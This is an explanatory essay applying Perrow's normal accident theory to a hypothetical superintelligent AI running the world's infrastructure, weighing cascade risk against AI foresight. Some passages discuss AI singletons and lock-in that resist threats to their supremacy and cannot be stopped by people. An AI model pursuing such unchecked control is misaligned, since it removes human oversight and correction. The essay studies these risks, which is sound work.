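# Normal accidents in a world run by one AI system: tight coupling, complexity and foresight

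## Perrow's theory and the idea of a world run by one system

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have catastrophic accidents even when competent people design and run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts can interact in ways nobody planned and in which a disturbance in one part forces changes in the others before anyone can work out what is happening.

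Perrow had reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and tankers in mind, but his argument can also be applied to a world in which one superintelligent AI system runs energy, food, transport, finance and communications. No such system exists. If one did, it might have excellent goals and still wreck what it was running, because accidents in Perrow's theory don't require malice. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he describes the purest case as one in which none of the designers, managers or operators did anything seriously wrong.

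### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat under high pressure from the reactor core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) wrote that the cause was probably a faulty check valve that had let water into the equipment for purifying the circuit. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did the same within seconds. This ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept decaying and at first gave off about 6 percent as much heat as the reactor produced in full operation.

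Emergency feedwater pumps started within half a minute, as they should have, but closed valves blocked the flow. Workers had shut a valve on each of the two emergency lines for a test two days earlier, and most likely nobody had reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The steam generators boiled dry within minutes, and it took eight minutes for an operator to find and open the valves.

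Pressure in the primary circuit had meanwhile risen and opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water regulates the pressure. The valve should have closed about thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the water that cooled the core began to escape through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it registered only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The drain pipe below the valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there.

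After two minutes, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, in which emergency pumps force water into the primary circuit. If the operators had left these pumps running, the accident would probably have stayed minor. But water in the reactor was starting to boil, and the steam pushed liquid water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level over the core, because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. So the operators took the high level in the pressurizer to mean that the whole circuit was full. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the plant. According to the chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A*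 (1979), they shut off one injection pump four and a half minutes into the accident and a second after ten and a half minutes.

More than an hour later, the main coolant pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water and shaking so badly that the operators stopped them as well. Water no longer covered the core, and it overheated. Two hours and twenty-two minutes after the relief valve had opened, someone closed a backup valve behind it. By then about a third of the coolant was gone. Over half the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received on average about 1 millirem of extra radiation, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

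Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators, and the President's Commission that investigated mostly did too. Perrow thought that cutting the injection was an error only in retrospect. He compared it with an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut the injection. That reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, the operators found the valve in time, and the core was not damaged. A memo urged Babcock & Wilcox to warn its customers, but it sat in the company's offices for months while experts there debated the point, some of them fearing that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer. After Three Mile Island the company did tell plants to keep the pumps running. Some months later another plant followed that instruction and it proved dangerous, so the advice moved back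 towards the old version. The right action depended on what kind of accident was under way, and the operators could not know that in time.

Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could have easily handled any one of them alone. A week after the accident, the NRC listed six. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and some failures mattered more than others. The blocked feedwater seems to have done little to the core directly; it mainly distracted the operators for eight minutes while they were losing coolant elsewhere. The physical damage came from the stuck valve together with the reduced injection. But reducing the injection looked sensible only because of the misleading light, the missing gauge and the spoiled temperature readings, so no single failure explains the accident. Davis-Besse was also a warning, so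 the accident may have been more preventable than Perrow said.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to the next along a path engineers anticipated, from system accidents, his other name for normal accidents. Perrow (2012) writes in *Getting to Catastrophe* that in a system accident, interactive complexity lets two or more failures combine in an unexpected way, and tight coupling turns that combination into a spreading collapse.

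Interactive complexity is the property of a system whose parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Its opposite is linearity, where effects follow the expected sequence or are at least plain to see. Perrow gives a list of marks by which to recognise each:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out in space |
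| Several parts depend on one shared component | Each part has its own connections |
| Subsystems connect with one another | Subsystems stand apart |
| Substitutes are hard to find | Substitutes are easy to find |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls, which affect each other | Separate controls, each with one purpose |
| Operators infer the state of the system indirectly | Operators observe it directly |
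| People understand some processes poorly | People understand the processes well |

The light on the relief valve is an example of indirect information. Perrow illustrates proximity with an unintended connection between cargo and engines on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past the seal around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

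Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication or the number of parts. Perrow calls the manufacture of fighter aircraft linear, though it is not simple. Most interactions in a complex system are also linear, and trouble starts in the few that are not. A course review of *Normal Accidents* at Ohio University gives the example of a system in which perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear, rather than 99 percent.

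Tight coupling is the property of a system in which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack, delay or substitution possible. Slack means spare time, stock, capacity or staff beyond what the plan requires, and a buffer is slack placed between two parts so that trouble in one does not at once reach the other. Again Perrow has a list:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
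|---|---|
| Processes cannot wait | Processes can stand idle for a while |
| Steps must come in a fixed order | The order of steps can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods will do |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | People can improvise substitutes |

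The last two rows matter most for what follows. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise a rescue with things that weren't intended for the purpose. In a tightly coupled one, they depend largely on what the designers planned beforehand, which is a problem if the accident is by definition something the designers did not foresee. They may also have little time to respond. Perrow notes that the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other manufacturers' designs allowed fifteen or thirty.

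Because a system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both, Perrow drew a chart with four quarters. His encyclopedia article explains an example from each. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects normal accidents in this quarter. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so a failure may be impossible to contain, but everyone can understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Odd interactions happen all the time, but another lecturer can stand in for an absent one, and the administration can delay or reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a fault in the middle does not combine in surprising ways with a fault near the end.

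Most of the infrastructure that a world-running AI would take over is less complex, in Perrow's sense, than a nuclear plant. He classed nuclear plants as tightly coupled and complex, but power grids, railways, shipping and airways as tightly coupled and fairly linear. He later suggested that global financial markets had recently joined the risky systems. Extending his theory to the whole world therefore requires arguing that joining these systems would create the complexity that most of them lack separately.

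### What "normal" means

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common, as many readers have assumed. Better training or stricter management can make them rarer but can't rule them out. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. System accidents are uncommon, and catastrophic ones are rarer still, because much else has to go wrong too. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, Perrow pointed out that hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had operated for decades and there had been only one Bhopal. Such a catastrophe requires a large toxic release, the right wind conditions, and people nearby who get no warning.

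Not every disaster in a dangerous industry is a normal accident. Perrow excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because in each of them people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He said the same of Fukushima, whose owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his 2012 essay he reserved the term for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and fails anyway. This narrow category is the relevant one for an AI system that is assumed to be capable and careful.

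### The organisational dilemma

Perrow doubted that any form of organisation could manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties call for opposite forms. In a tightly coupled system, things happen fast and in a fixed order, and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole, so decisions need to be made centrally and obeyed immediately. Complex interactions call for decentralised decisions, because the people close to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of a strange combination of small failures, and they need the freedom to set the manual aside when it does not fit. A dam can be run from the centre and a university by its departments, but a nuclear plant needs both quick obedience to orders from above and discretion among its operators, and Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both".

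Perrow found that risky systems usually erred on the side of centralisation, and he thought this suited the people who design and manage them. He mentions a highly centralised and authoritarian organisation as one possible remedy, but thought it might not be benign. He also quotes an engineer who had written up a serious failure at a chemical plant. The engineer wrote that if a system is so complex that it takes "superhuman operators" to keep it within safe limits, "then it needs some modification". Putting a superintelligent AI in charge of the world would supply the superhuman operator instead of modifying the system. It is an open question whether an AI with sensors in every plant would escape the dilemma by being at the centre and on the spot at the same time, or would have the same conflict between its own central and local processes.

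### Authority and integration

The usual term for a world under one authority is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligence, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton of some type.

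A world controller is a kind of singleton: a single AI system that directly runs the world's main infrastructure and economy. The definition of a singleton does not require such direct control. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent singleton might only enforce certain background conditions, such as basic security, and that its subjects might hardly notice it from day to day. It could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals.

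Unity of authority, where one agent has the final say over everything, is different from operational integration, where the working parts of the world depend on one another from moment to moment. A university has one president but is still Perrow's standard example of loose coupling. A power grid can be divided among many companies with nobody in overall charge, and a fault on one company's lines can still reach the others within seconds.

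Perrow's theory predicts trouble for a world controller to the extent that the controller ties the working parts together, not merely because it has final authority over them. At present the ties may be looser than they look. When the year 2000 arrived and some computers mishandled the date, some cash machines, traffic lights and power plants failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow found this very reassuring. He concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. An AI system could remove that looseness to gain efficiency, or preserve it if it understood its value.

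Authority still carries its own risk. Bostrom says of a singleton that turns bad that "all the eggs are in one basket," since no rival state remains to intervene or set a better example. Honest mistakes pose a similar risk, because if one system makes every important decision, even regions with no physical link share that system.

A cascade spreads from part to part because each failure overloads or disables the next part. When a power line fails, for example, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and fail in turn. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency, and none of them causes the others to fail. At Three Mile Island, the two emergency feedwater lines were meant to back each other up, but the same maintenance routine had probably disabled both.

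A buffer can stop a cascade, but it would not have helped with the feedwater lines, which needed separate checks or different procedures. Adding more backups is not a sure remedy either, since Perrow, following an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, warns that extra components add complexity and can themselves become a source of common-mode failures. A world controller might guard against cascades by storing grain and spare transformers in every region, but a single error in its reasoning could still lead every region to use them wrongly on the same day.

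There are four main positions on whether such a world would be heading for a normal accident. Some people apply Perrow's theory to the whole world and argue that total integration would eventually cause a catastrophe, however intelligent the controller is. Others argue that superhuman foresight would prevent this, because the controller could find the dangerous combinations of failures before they occurred. A third group agrees that integration is dangerous but argues that control by one authority doesn't require it, since the controller could deliberately keep the world loosely coupled. A fourth group rejects the framework because they think Perrow's theory is the wrong tool for predicting which systems will fail.

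## The case that total integration makes catastrophe a matter of time

People who expect total integration to end in catastrophe reason that small failures never stop, and that joining the world's systems gives those failures more ways to combine and spread. They also argue that a world under one authority has no outsiders to limit the damage, and that even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if it lasts long enough. The argument has to be assembled from several writers, most of whom were writing about other subjects. Bostrom discussed world orders in general, Perrow wrote about corporations and hazardous industries, and David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, wrote about technology.

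### No outsiders to limit the damage

Bostrom points out that when a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, the rest of the world limits how far the failure goes. Competitors may overtake it, other countries may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology from abroad may eventually reach those who stay, and more successful societies give them a model for reform or revolution. None of this would happen in a bad singleton, because it all depends on the existence of other societies.

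A controller with good goals could lose the same protection. Suppose it used one soil management method in every farming region, and the method raised harvests for twenty years before ruining the land. In a divided world, some countries would probably have kept to other methods. Their harvests would reveal the mistake, and they could sell grain to the countries that had made it. Under the controller, no region would have farmed differently, so there would be no other harvests to compare against or buy from.

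Opponents of world government have made related points. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that rivals make it harder for totalitarian states to last, because to keep up with freer countries, these states must expose their future leaders to outside influences that undermine their loyalty. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and an AI that doesn't age might not need successors. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could hardly escape a global state by moving, and that it would end useful competition between jurisdictions.

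The economist Robin Hanson suggests that a large system may also decay without any attack or obvious mistake. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he gives the example of software. Programmers add features and adapt the code to new hardware, which links parts that used to be separate. Each further change takes more work, until the owners have the program rewritten from scratch. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, and empires fall. Biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves, even though the organisms and firms inside them decline. Some of this evidence is mixed, since firms grow more slowly as they age but don't seem to die at a higher rate. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like the systems that decay or the ones that renew themselves, and leaves the question open. If a world system did decay, there would be nobody outside it to write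 a replacement.

The controller might not detect the decay either. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls a single superintelligent governing agent a catastrophic single point of failure, however capable it is. Institutional decay is hard to detect from within, and better analysis doesn't help if the agent's own objective has decayed.

All these arguments apply best to slow failures. Emigration and reform take years, so they would do little about a cascade that is over in an hour. Rival states also cause disasters, and Bostrom counts preventing arms races among the main advantages of a singleton. Having no outsiders makes recovery harder but doesn't by itself make accidents more frequent.

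### Concentration

In his later work, Perrow worried about concentration as well as complexity. He argued that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks were doing more damage because industries stored more hazardous material, more people lived in risky places, and power over communications, finance and transport had become more concentrated. He thought the world needed "vast decentralizations" but saw the opposite happening.

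His examples are mostly American. By 1910 mergers had reduced hundreds of railway companies to four, and the largest companies had bought some regional lines that were safer and more efficient than their own. The law kept commercial and investment banking apart from the 1930s until 1999, when it began to allow one firm to do both. The risky, highly profitable investment side then came to dominate. When the financial system failed in 2008, tight coupling let the failures cascade.

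Perrow does not count the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, because firms had ignored years of warnings. His examples therefore support the claim that concentration makes a failure larger, but not the claim that a careful manager could not have prevented it. Small scale does not guarantee survival either. Perrow admired the small, inventive textile firms around Philadelphia, but they declined at the end of the nineteenth century along with the huge integrated mills of New England, when both faced foreign competition and cheaper labour in the southern states.

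### The fragile world hypothesis

Catastrophe becomes a matter of time only if the risk persists or grows. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives reasons to expect it to grow. The paper starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on each other. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will grow more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

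Farming is his main example. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed the farm has or what it usually orders.

Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails with probability F_i, independently of the others, the probability that the whole system fails is

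1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the parts' chances of surviving are multiplied together, which gives the chance that they all survive. Suppose each of the old farm's three inputs had a 2 percent chance of failing in a year. The farm's risk would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. With fifty such inputs it would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

Real farms don't fail that often, because inputs have become more reliable or have substitutes. Fifty inputs would be as safe as the original three if each failed only 0.12 percent of the time. If each kept its 2 percent risk but had an equally reliable and fully independent backup, the farm's risk would fall to about 2 percent, below the old farm's. The formula therefore gives the effect of adding dependencies when nothing else changes. Anyone who claims that fragility will grow also needs to explain why people won't compensate.

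Manheim states his assumptions openly and says what would refute each of them:

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| New technology keeps favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport | New technology favours robustness in all the critical systems, as fault-tolerant computing arguably does already |
| Growth keeps absorbing effort, so resources never become overabundant | Resources outrun demand, and robustness becomes easy to afford |
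| Fragility is hard to identify, so some failures come as a surprise | Failures become easy to anticipate, and engineers can add a specific backup for each |

Manheim sets three conditions for collapse, beyond the fragility of individual systems. Society must depend on complex systems that it can't replace with simpler ones, perhaps because it has scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew the old methods have left. Failures must be rare enough that, before one occurs, people build far more than they could maintain or replace. And the failures must either trigger each other or share a cause.

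The last condition matters most here, because independent failures almost never coincide. If each of five regions had an independent 1 percent chance of losing its food system in a given year, all five would lose theirs in the same year about once in ten billion years. If a single flaw caused all five losses, they would happen together about once a century.

Manheim gives several examples of hidden sharing. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut. A study he cites found that 12 to 13 percent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. The Spectre flaws in computer processors are closer to the case of a world controller. They affected every processor that used a certain technique to speed up its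 work. These processors shared a method rather than a part, much as every region would share the controller's reasoning.

A world controller would also remove one of Manheim's main reasons to expect fragility. He argues that firms spend too little on resilience because a firm can lose no more than itself, while its failure harms others. A controller that ran everything would bear the whole loss. It might also be much better at finding hidden fragility, which would cast doubt on his third assumption. Manheim says effective global governance could plausibly reduce the risk. His hypothesis therefore supports this position only if the danger from shared mistakes outweighs these benefits, and he doesn't compare the two.

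### Counting combinations and years

The number of ways parts can interact grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, while a system of 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, and a system of 10,000 parts has over 400 trillion possible sets of four.

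By the same arithmetic, integration should create complexity that the separate systems lacked. One hundred unconnected systems of 100 parts each contain about 16 million triples of parts within the same system. If a controller linked all the systems so that any part could affect any other, without adding new parts, the number would rise to 167 billion, about 10,000 times as many.

Most of these combinations would be harmless. If one triple in a billion were dangerous, a fully linked system of 10,000 parts would contain about 167 dangerous ones, while the 100 separate systems would probably contain none. If only one in a trillion were dangerous, the linked system would probably contain none either. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it may change as systems grow. Designers can also limit which parts affect each other, as Perrow advised in favoring modular designs.

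Designers remove the dangerous combinations they find, so the ones that remain are mostly those they missed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Perrow to describe failure as a "normal" behaviour that a system is already capable of, and that its designers would probably have eliminated if they had foreseen it. On this view, a long record without accidents may only mean that the remaining combinations are rare.

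A small annual risk of catastrophe becomes a large one over a long enough period. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over a century, 63 percent over 1,000 years and more than 99 percent over 5,000. Hanson uses a similar calculation in Overcoming Bias' *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal. To have an even chance of living 83 years, or about a thousand months, that person would need a monthly risk below 0.07 percent. Hanson notes that inner divisions help protect people, because most of the mind rarely supports such an act even when part of it does. A world government without similar divisions would lack that protection.

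The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls towards zero. If it started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the total risk over an unlimited future would be only about 13 percent. Catastrophe is therefore a matter of time if the risk has a floor above zero, but may not be if the controller keeps learning. Perrow argues that complex, tightly coupled systems have such a floor, but it is an assumption that the world as a whole has one.

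### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Writers applied Perrow's theory to AI well before AI systems could run much infrastructure. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, wrote that regulators should treat such accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". He argued that many AI systems are opaque and that networked ones can act too fast for people to stop an error. Like Perrow, he warned that safety features can cause accidents, and he added that operators may trust these features too much. Near misses may also be hard to recognize in AI systems, so people would get less warning than they do from other machines.

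Maas allowed for exceptions, such as an algorithm that advises on prison sentences. It may be biased, but slow human organisations act on its output, which leaves time to notice errors. He expected the worst problems where rivals compete on speed, as in war and high-frequency trading. A world controller would have no such rivals, so this part of his argument doesn't apply to it. But if it acted directly on the world, it would remove the slow human steps that he saw as a protection.

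Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, come closer to describing a whole world under AI. They consider AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could no longer stop. They write that if AI turned the world as a whole into a "tightly coupled complex system", Perrow's theory would imply that catastrophic failures are the default expectation. As a counterpoint, they cite research on high reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology, sometimes for decades, with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. They ask, but do not answer, whether an AI system could be as safe over the indefinite future.

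Critch and Krueger's "Human Fragility Argument" gives one reason why a mistake on this scale could be fatal. People need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and oxygen levels, as well as water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a powerful system that changed the planet without trying to keep it habitable would probably end human life. The argument is much weaker against a controller that works hard to keep conditions within those limits, but Critch and Krueger say it is hard to tell how much risk would remain without a rigorous theory of global human safety.

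Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed the AI systems of the time in the complex but loosely coupled quarter of Perrow's chart, with universities, because few of those systems fed their output directly into others. They placed future systems next to nuclear plants. They added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling: AI is easy to obtain, and it is incomplete, meaning that it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar settings. They concluded that a normal accident was "only a matter of time", though they did not expect AI to cause severe destruction soon. They also said that Chernobyl had unfolded much as Perrow outlined, though Perrow himself blamed it on management failures. They suggested that an easy way to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car's controls was to make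 the user confirm each operation.

Since 2025, researchers have described in more detail how AI could tie separate systems together. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, calls AI systems "hyper-connectors" that join previously separate domains. It describes a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics, where one failure could spread rapidly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, adds that AI links systems through software in ways that older models of interdependence do not fully capture. If many operators use the same AI model, someone who compromises it can affect all of them at once. Both works show how systems could become coupled worldwide without anyone deciding to create a world controller.

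*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research arguing that AI agents that are individually safe can form an unsafe system, even without an attacker. This is close to Perrow's original point, and it matters for a world controller made up of many agents under one authority. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

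In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) read Perrow's theory as one of "structural inevitability" and apply accident research to the companies that build AI. They argue that organisations come to accept warning signs as normal when nothing bad follows, as NASA did with damaged seals before it lost the *Challenger* shuttle in 1986. A century without accidents under a world controller could give the people who rely on it, or perhaps the system itself, the same false confidence. But Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often accepting warning signs as normal ends in failure.

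### From some accident to a global one

Even if a serious accident is inevitable, it could be smaller than the largest the system allows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to disaster into stages: an AI failure has serious effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, and a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows. Permanent collapse or extinction would also require recovery to fail. The paper argues that each transition needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. People live in many different places and conditions, and some may be able to adapt even after a severe disaster.

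Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on these transitions. Suppose a serious accident begins somewhere once a year and has a 10 percent chance of spreading worldwide. If it spreads, there is a 10 percent chance that every attempt to stop it fails, and if they all fail, a 10 percent chance that it grows into a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would then happen once every thousand years on average. If integration raised each chance to 50 percent, it would happen once every eight years on average. The works discussed above give reasons to think that integration would raise the chances of spreading and of failed intervention, but none estimates by how much, and the last transition is mostly an assumption.

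The containment building kept the Three Mile Island accident from becoming a public disaster, and it didn't depend on anyone in the control room understanding what was wrong. If a world controller ran the reactors, the emergency services and the food reserves meant for the aftermath, one error in its reasoning could disable them all. Their failures would then not be independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the risk of a global catastrophe.

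## The case that a superintelligent controller could foresee and prevent accidents

Perrow took his evidence from systems that people ran, and his idea of a normal accident depends on what people can understand. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that operators can't comprehend the events that lead to one. A superintelligent controller might easily understand interactions that baffle a human crew, so a plant that is dangerously complex for people could be fairly simple for it.

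People who trust in foresight read Perrow's theory as an account of human limits. Operators can't understand the interactions or act in time, and no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once. A world controller would presumably run as many copies of one mind, which would think fast and share what they knew. That would ease all of these limits, though some more than others.

### Understanding the interactions

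At Three Mile Island, much of the relevant information was available but scattered between the control room and the manufacturer's offices. A controller could have read the memo about Davis-Besse as soon as somebody wrote it. Even without a gauge for the water over the core, it could have compared the coolant's temperature with its pressure and worked out that the water was boiling. Some copies of the controller could have investigated whether a valve was stuck while others considered different explanations. Closing the backup valve would have tested the stuck-valve explanation almost at once.

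Finding dangerous combinations before they happen is much harder. A controller that checked a billion combinations a second would need about five days to check every set of four parts in a system of 10,000. Sets of five would take 26 years, and sets of six about 44,000 years. The order and timing of the failures also matter, which adds to the count. The controller would therefore have to understand the system well enough to rule out whole classes of combinations without checking each one.

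A superintelligent controller could also deliberately search for failures. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI agent against disturbances chosen to make it fail, instead of random ones. The method exposed failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced, so that training could address them. The experiment also suggests that an agent trained only against random disturbances may still have catastrophic faults that first appear in real use.

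A controller that learns from the system it runs may even lose knowledge while things go well. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of early adaptive controllers, which kept re-estimating how their equipment responded. Some ran steadily for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled again. During the calm period, the equipment varied too little for the controller to learn from, so its estimates drifted until control failed. The oscillation then supplied enough information to correct them. A superintelligence would know about this problem and could deliberately disturb the system to keep its estimates accurate, but disturbing the world's food or power supply would carry its own risks.

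### Acting in time

How tightly coupled a system is depends partly on how fast its operator can think. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, points out that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons. If a controller thought a thousand times faster than a person, the eight minutes that passed before an operator opened the feedwater valves at Three Mile Island would give it the equivalent of more than five days to think, and the two minutes in which a steam generator could boil dry would give it 33 hours.

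Faster thinking can make up for a lack of time to decide, but not for a lack of stock or substitutes. It also doesn't speed up physical processes such as a valve opening or wheat ripening. If a region has no spare transformers, the controller can help only if it sees the need early enough to build some. Finnveden and colleagues also expect faster thinking to speed up technological and social change, so the controller might have to manage a world that changes faster.

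Distance would also matter more to a fast mind. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth through optical fibre. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, sending a question there and getting the answer back would seem to take over three minutes. In the fastest emergencies, the copy at the plant would have to act without waiting for a reply.

### Central and local at once

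Perrow thought that an organisation could not both make its staff obey the centre quickly and let them use their own judgement. Human staff may not know or share the aims of the people at the top, who can't see what the staff see. Copies of one AI would start with the same goals and knowledge, so a local copy could depart from the plan and still do roughly what the centre would have ordered.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe high reliability organisations as a human version of this arrangement. These organisations leave decisions to the people on the spot but use a shared culture to centralise goals and attention to safety. That culture takes continuous training to maintain and can still erode. The organisation researcher Scott Snook used the term "practical drift" for the slow departure of everyday practice from written procedure. Staff find shortcuts that work in normal times but leave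 them unprepared for an emergency that suddenly demands close coordination.

AI systems might resist such drift better. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting them to an earlier, well-tested state, and having systems that have changed little supervise those that have learned more. Resetting a local copy would remove its bad habits but also the local experience that was Perrow's reason for wanting local decisions, so the institution would have to decide which lessons to keep.

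Shared goals don't guarantee compatible actions either. Suppose ten copies each manage a region, all see a shortage coming, and all order grain from the same reserve. Each order is sensible, but together they empty the reserve. The copies could avoid this by consulting each other, and they would usually have time. Even a fault that spreads in a few seconds leaves time for several exchanges across the world and many more within a region. A controller would probably come closer to escaping this dilemma than the other human limits.

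### Fewer surprises from rivals

Putting everything under one controller might also make the world less complex. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of Perrow's theory, centralisation lowers complexity but raises coupling, and decentralisation does the opposite. Rivals hide their plans and react to each other in ways none of them intended. In a small example from Williams and Yampolskiy's review of AI failures, bots built to edit Wikipedia ended up competing with each other's edits. A single controller would have no such contests among its own parts. It would also know who supplied whom, so a shared supplier like the carmakers' pigment factory would not surprise it.

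The tighter coupling is a real drawback, but a superintelligent controller may handle it better than people do, because it thinks faster and can do more about a disturbance before it spreads. The argument from unification therefore depends on the argument from speed, and it applies only to surprises that come from rivalry or secrecy. The oil that seeped into the engine room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* had nothing to do with competition, and joining physical systems would create more opportunities for accidents of that kind.

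### Institutions that last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. They focus on roughly human-level AI rather than superintelligence, because they understand human-level AI better and think it is enough for the argument.

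Finnveden and colleagues base much of their case on redundancy. If three machines do the same calculation, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03 percent. With five machines it is about 0.001 percent. In a long calculation, the machines can repeat each part and pass on the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, so a calculation of *w* operations needs only about *w* log *w* with error correction. The institution would also keep copies of its software, and the resources to rebuild, all over the Earth, so only a global event could destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century.

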